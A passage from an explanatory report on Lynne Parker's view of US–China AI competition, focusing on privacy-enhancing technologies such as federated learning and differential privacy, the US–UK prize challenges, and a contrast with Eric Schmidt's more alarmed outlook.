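The United States has no comparable general AI law. The closest federal equivalent is guidance that covers only the government's own use of AI. Under Trump, the Office of Management and Budget replaced the 2024 guidance in 2025, but still required agencies to take extra care with high-impact uses.

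## How did Parker describe competition with China?

Parker talked about competition with China mainly in terms of how the United States should behave. She used China as an example of how not to use AI, wanted democracies to develop better uses together, and said US competitiveness would depend on the country's people. Her most specific idea was that privacy technology could help democracies make up for China's advantage in data.

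### China as a warning

In the June 2021 AP interview, which The Republic carried, Parker linked Europe's efforts to limit risky AI with "like-minded countries coming together" to show how to use the technology appropriately. She contrasted this with human rights violations in "China and other authoritarian countries". The AP's reporter, not Parker, gave the examples of social credit scoring and all-seeing surveillance.

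At the Fortune conference that November, an interviewer asked Parker to compare the American and Chinese approaches. She said the United States did not want to use technology to "repress people or to suppress opinions", Reilly reported. She did not say whether China was ahead or behind in research, chips or military AI.

Parker came closest to addressing military competition when she discussed good and bad uses of AI. She said China had a "civil-military fusion", its policy of moving technology and expertise between civilian organisations and the armed forces. She responded that the United States should "always do it the right way on our side" by following the principles that the Defense Department, civilian agencies and intelligence agencies had set for themselves.

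Here Parker described how she wanted Americans to act, but not what they should do if China used civilian research to build better weapons. Her contrast with China was also less sharp than it sounded, because Congress had told her office to help civilian agencies and the Pentagon share AI research. She was really contrasting the rules each country's military followed.

### Allies and talent

Parker also supported international cooperation for reasons unrelated to China. The Brookings Institution's *Aligning Technology Governance with Democratic Values* (2021) records a panel on such cooperation at which she spoke on 27 October 2021. She did not mention China, although the host had opened the event by warning about Chinese and Russian investment in AI.

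At Brookings, Parker said international collaboration would support American leadership in research. Jon Whittle, who ran the data science arm of Australia's national science agency, had suggested a global network of AI centres, and she said she loved the idea. Some of the American AI research institutes already had foreign partners. Parker thought countries largely agreed on the principles of trustworthy AI and now needed to work out how to apply them. She said they could share methods without everyone having to "do it the same way".

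In her August 2022 exit interview with Federal News Network, Parker said "the key determinant to global competitiveness comes back to our people". She tied competitiveness closely to education and training, and saw wider access to computing and data as a way to bring more people into research. She also described efforts to bring experts into government, including a planned job category for AI work and an AI track in a fellowship programme for people from industry and universities. The article does not mention China, so it is better evidence of her general view of competitiveness than of her view of China.

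### Could privacy technology offset China's advantage in data?

At the Fortune conference, Parker said that one of China's big advantages was its "massive amounts of data". She thought democracies could compete better if they cooperated using privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people learn from data without exposing individual records. She argued that democracies have plenty of useful data between them, but privacy rules make it hard to combine. With these technologies, they would get some of the benefit of a much larger collection and keep their privacy protections.

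One such technique is federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together while each keeps its own data. Suppose a hospital in Tennessee has records of 3,000 pneumonia patients and a hospital in Manchester has 1,000. They want a model that predicts who will need intensive care:

1. A coordinator sends both hospitals the same starting model. It includes a number, called a weight, for how strongly age affects the prediction.
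2. Each hospital adjusts the model to fit its own patients. Tennessee gets a weight of 1.4 for age, and Manchester gets 1.2.
3. The hospitals send these weights to the coordinator, but no patient records.
4. The coordinator averages the weights, counting Tennessee's three times because it has three times as many patients. The new weight is (3 × 1.4 + 1.2) ÷ 4 = 1.35.
5. The coordinator sends the new model back, and they repeat the process, often dozens of times.

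### What are the costs?

The first drawback is lower accuracy. Jackson, Yan and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of cooperation in *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia*, using the records of 22,234 patients from six HIV clinics in five countries. They scored models by how often they gave a higher risk to a patient who died within a year than to one who survived, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Models trained at single clinics scored 0.747, the best federated model scored 0.758, and the best model trained on pooled records scored 0.762. Federated learning therefore gave the clinics about three quarters of the benefit of pooling, though even pooling improved the score only slightly.

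The loss can be larger when the participants differ a lot. In *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction*, Tertulino (2025) divided 466,351 American hospital admissions among five care units, including a maternity unit with only one death in more than 20,000 admissions. The best federated model scored 0.897 on the same scale, compared with 0.929 with pooled data.

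The second drawback is that the weights can leak information. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, found that shared updates can reveal the data behind them and that earlier work had underestimated this leakage. It is less clear how often this would happen in practice. *SPEAR++* (2025), another study of attacks that exploit this leakage, described the conditions under which they pose a realistic threat as "poorly understood".

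Hospitals can reduce the leakage with secure aggregation, which hides each hospital's update from the coordinator. In the example, Tennessee contributes 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 and Manchester contributes 1.2. If they secretly agree on a random number, say 7, Tennessee can send 4.2 + 7 = 11.2 and Manchester can send 1.2 − 7 = −5.8. The coordinator can't tell what either hospital contributed, but the total is still 5.4, and 5.4 ÷ 4 is still 1.35.

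If Manchester's connection fails halfway through, the random numbers no longer cancel out. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that the hospitals therefore need rules on whether to wait, continue or restart. Two hospitals are also too few, because Manchester could work out Tennessee's weight from the average and its own.

Secure aggregation does not protect information that remains in the finished model. For that, the hospitals could use differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the model and adds random noise to hide the remaining effect. This gives a mathematical guarantee, but the noise makes the model less accurate.

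Differential privacy can make language models much less capable. Google reported in *VaultGemma* (2025) that a one-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy throughout performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. It scored 11 per cent on a general knowledge test, against 40 per cent for a newer Google model of the same size without this protection, though some of that gap may come from the newer model's better training methods. Google found no sign that the private model had memorised its training text. Training used 2,048 specialised chips and about 518,000 examples per step. Such large batches help because they spread the noise added for privacy over more examples.

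### Does the argument work?

Parker's argument works fairly well for medicine and similar fields, where useful data is spread among many organisations that can't easily share it. Small organisations gain most from federated learning. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) studied 21 Brazilian hospitals and found significant gains mainly in those with fewer than 500 patients.

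This is less encouraging for the United States, which would probably be the largest partner in many such projects. In the HIV study, Haiti had about 60 per cent of the patients and gained almost nothing from the other clinics, though size was not the only reason, because its epidemic also differed from theirs. Still, a federation of democracies might help smaller allies much more than it helped the United States, and it could make the alliance stronger as a whole.

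The broader claim, that these methods would offset China's advantage in data, is harder to defend. First, China can use them too. WeBank, a Chinese bank, released a well-known open-source toolkit for federated learning in 2019. Second, a large amount of data is an advantage only if it suits the task. Google trained its private language model on mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles, and China has no obvious advantage in those.

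Third, Parker may have overstated how free Chinese organisations were to use personal data. She said that America's competitors did not "necessarily have any guardrails", but China's Personal Information Protection Law had taken effect about a week before she spoke. The law restricts companies much more than it restricts the state, so her point was stronger for government surveillance than for commercial AI.

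Newer research has extended the idea to language models. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a model whose parts different organisations can train separately on private data and then combine. Adding these parts to one trained on public data improved performance by an average of 41 per cent, and an owner could later withdraw its part without anyone retraining the rest. Democracies could use such a system to share model parts trained on archives they couldn't publish. But a model can memorise some of its training data even if the data is never shared, so they might still need differential privacy and have to accept its drawbacks.

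### What did the government do about it?

The United States and Britain acted on a version of the idea within a month of Parker's remarks. They announced joint prize challenges for privacy-enhancing technologies at President Biden's Summit for Democracy on 8 December 2021, according to the UK government's *US and UK to partner on prize challenges to advance Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*. Eric Lander, the head of OSTP, said the technologies could support democratic values against "authoritarian exploitation of emerging technologies". The challenges must have been in preparation before Parker spoke, so she was probably describing a policy already under way.

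In June 2022, OSTP's *Request for Information on Advancing Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2022) sought ideas for a national strategy on behalf of Parker's National AI Initiative Office and two other bodies. Nearly 300 members of the public had given their views at three meetings that month, according to the White House (2022).

The challenges opened in July 2022 with a prize pool of $1.6 million (NSF, *U.S. and U.K. Launch Innovation Prize Challenges in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*). One was to detect financial crime, and the other was to forecast a person's risk of infection in a pandemic. Both called for federated learning and used realistic but artificial data. According to the White House (2023), other teams attacked the entries in the final phase to try to recover the training data, and the results helped decide the winners, who included teams from Rutgers, Carnegie Mellon and Cambridge.

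This was a sensible test of the technology because it measured both usefulness and leakage. But the prize pool was less than a tenth of what the government spent on a single AI research institute. Using artificial data also spared the teams much of the legal and practical difficulty of getting real banks and hospitals in two countries to cooperate.

### How did Eric Schmidt describe the same competition?

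Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was much more alarmed. He chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up to study the technology's effect on national security. On 17 May 2021 he said that the United States had a few years to act, and that if it did not act soon, "we will lose". He thought a country that lost its lead would be unlikely to regain it for generations, according to the Brookings Institution's *A National Strategy for AI Innovation* (2021).

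Schmidt also set more specific goals. He wanted the government to be ready for AI by 2025 and to stay two generations ahead of China in chips. He argued that software spreads too easily to control, unlike hardware. His fellow commissioner Gilman Louie said the United States already had a two-generation lead in chip design and software but relied on factories abroad. Many of the most important factories were in Taiwan, about 110 miles from China. The commission recommended $35 billion in federal funding for American chip production.

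Parker did not discuss chips in her three interviews or at Brookings, and she set no deadline. This makes her account less useful for deciding what to do first. Chips matter to her proposal because training with differential privacy takes a lot of computing power. A lead in hardware would make it easier for democracies to use the protections she wanted.

Parker and Schmidt agreed on much else. Schmidt called for partnerships with Europe, Japan, South Korea and other allies, for AI systems that respected democratic values, and for much more training. He also wanted to attract foreign experts through immigration, whereas Parker's exit interview was about developing talent at home. Their jobs probably explain some of the difference in tone, since Schmidt led a commission on national security and Parker ran an office that coordinated research.

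### A global project or a race?

Ryan Calo, who had contrasted the "global project" on Biden's AI website with Trump's race to win, also thought Parker suited the Biden administration better. He told the AP he couldn't imagine her driving around with an "America First" bumper sticker and called her a believer in expertise.

But the AP also observed that officials under both presidents were willing to criticise China for the kinds of AI that the United States and its allies should avoid. Competition also remained a concern under Biden. In July 2021 his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that America's competitors saw big data as a strategic asset and that the country had to do the same, according to Defense One's *Sullivan* (2021). He added that data security and privacy were central to national competitiveness. Parker made a similar argument about privacy technology, so Calo's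 contrast describes the website better than the policy.

### Her return in 2025

Parker returned to OSTP in January 2025, at the start of Trump's second term, and became its principal deputy director. The next month, the administration asked the public for ideas for its AI Action Plan. In the White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), Parker called the plan the first step in "securing and advancing American AI dominance". This was much more assertive than her language about leadership and cooperation as director. But the quotation comes from a press release that also described "global AI dominance" as the aim of Trump's order, so it is limited evidence that her own views had changed.

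On its AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the administration goes further, describing the United States as in "a race to achieve global dominance" and promising that the country will win. Parker is not known to have written or repeated that sentence.

Parker left in August 2025, less than three weeks after the Action Plan came out, and FedScoop reported her departure on 12 August. In a LinkedIn post quoted by MeriTalk, she said she had come back to help OSTP "hit the ground running" and was now returning to retirement in Tennessee. She highlighted achievements including national initiatives on AI innovation and education, progress on drones, and a "gold standard" for science.
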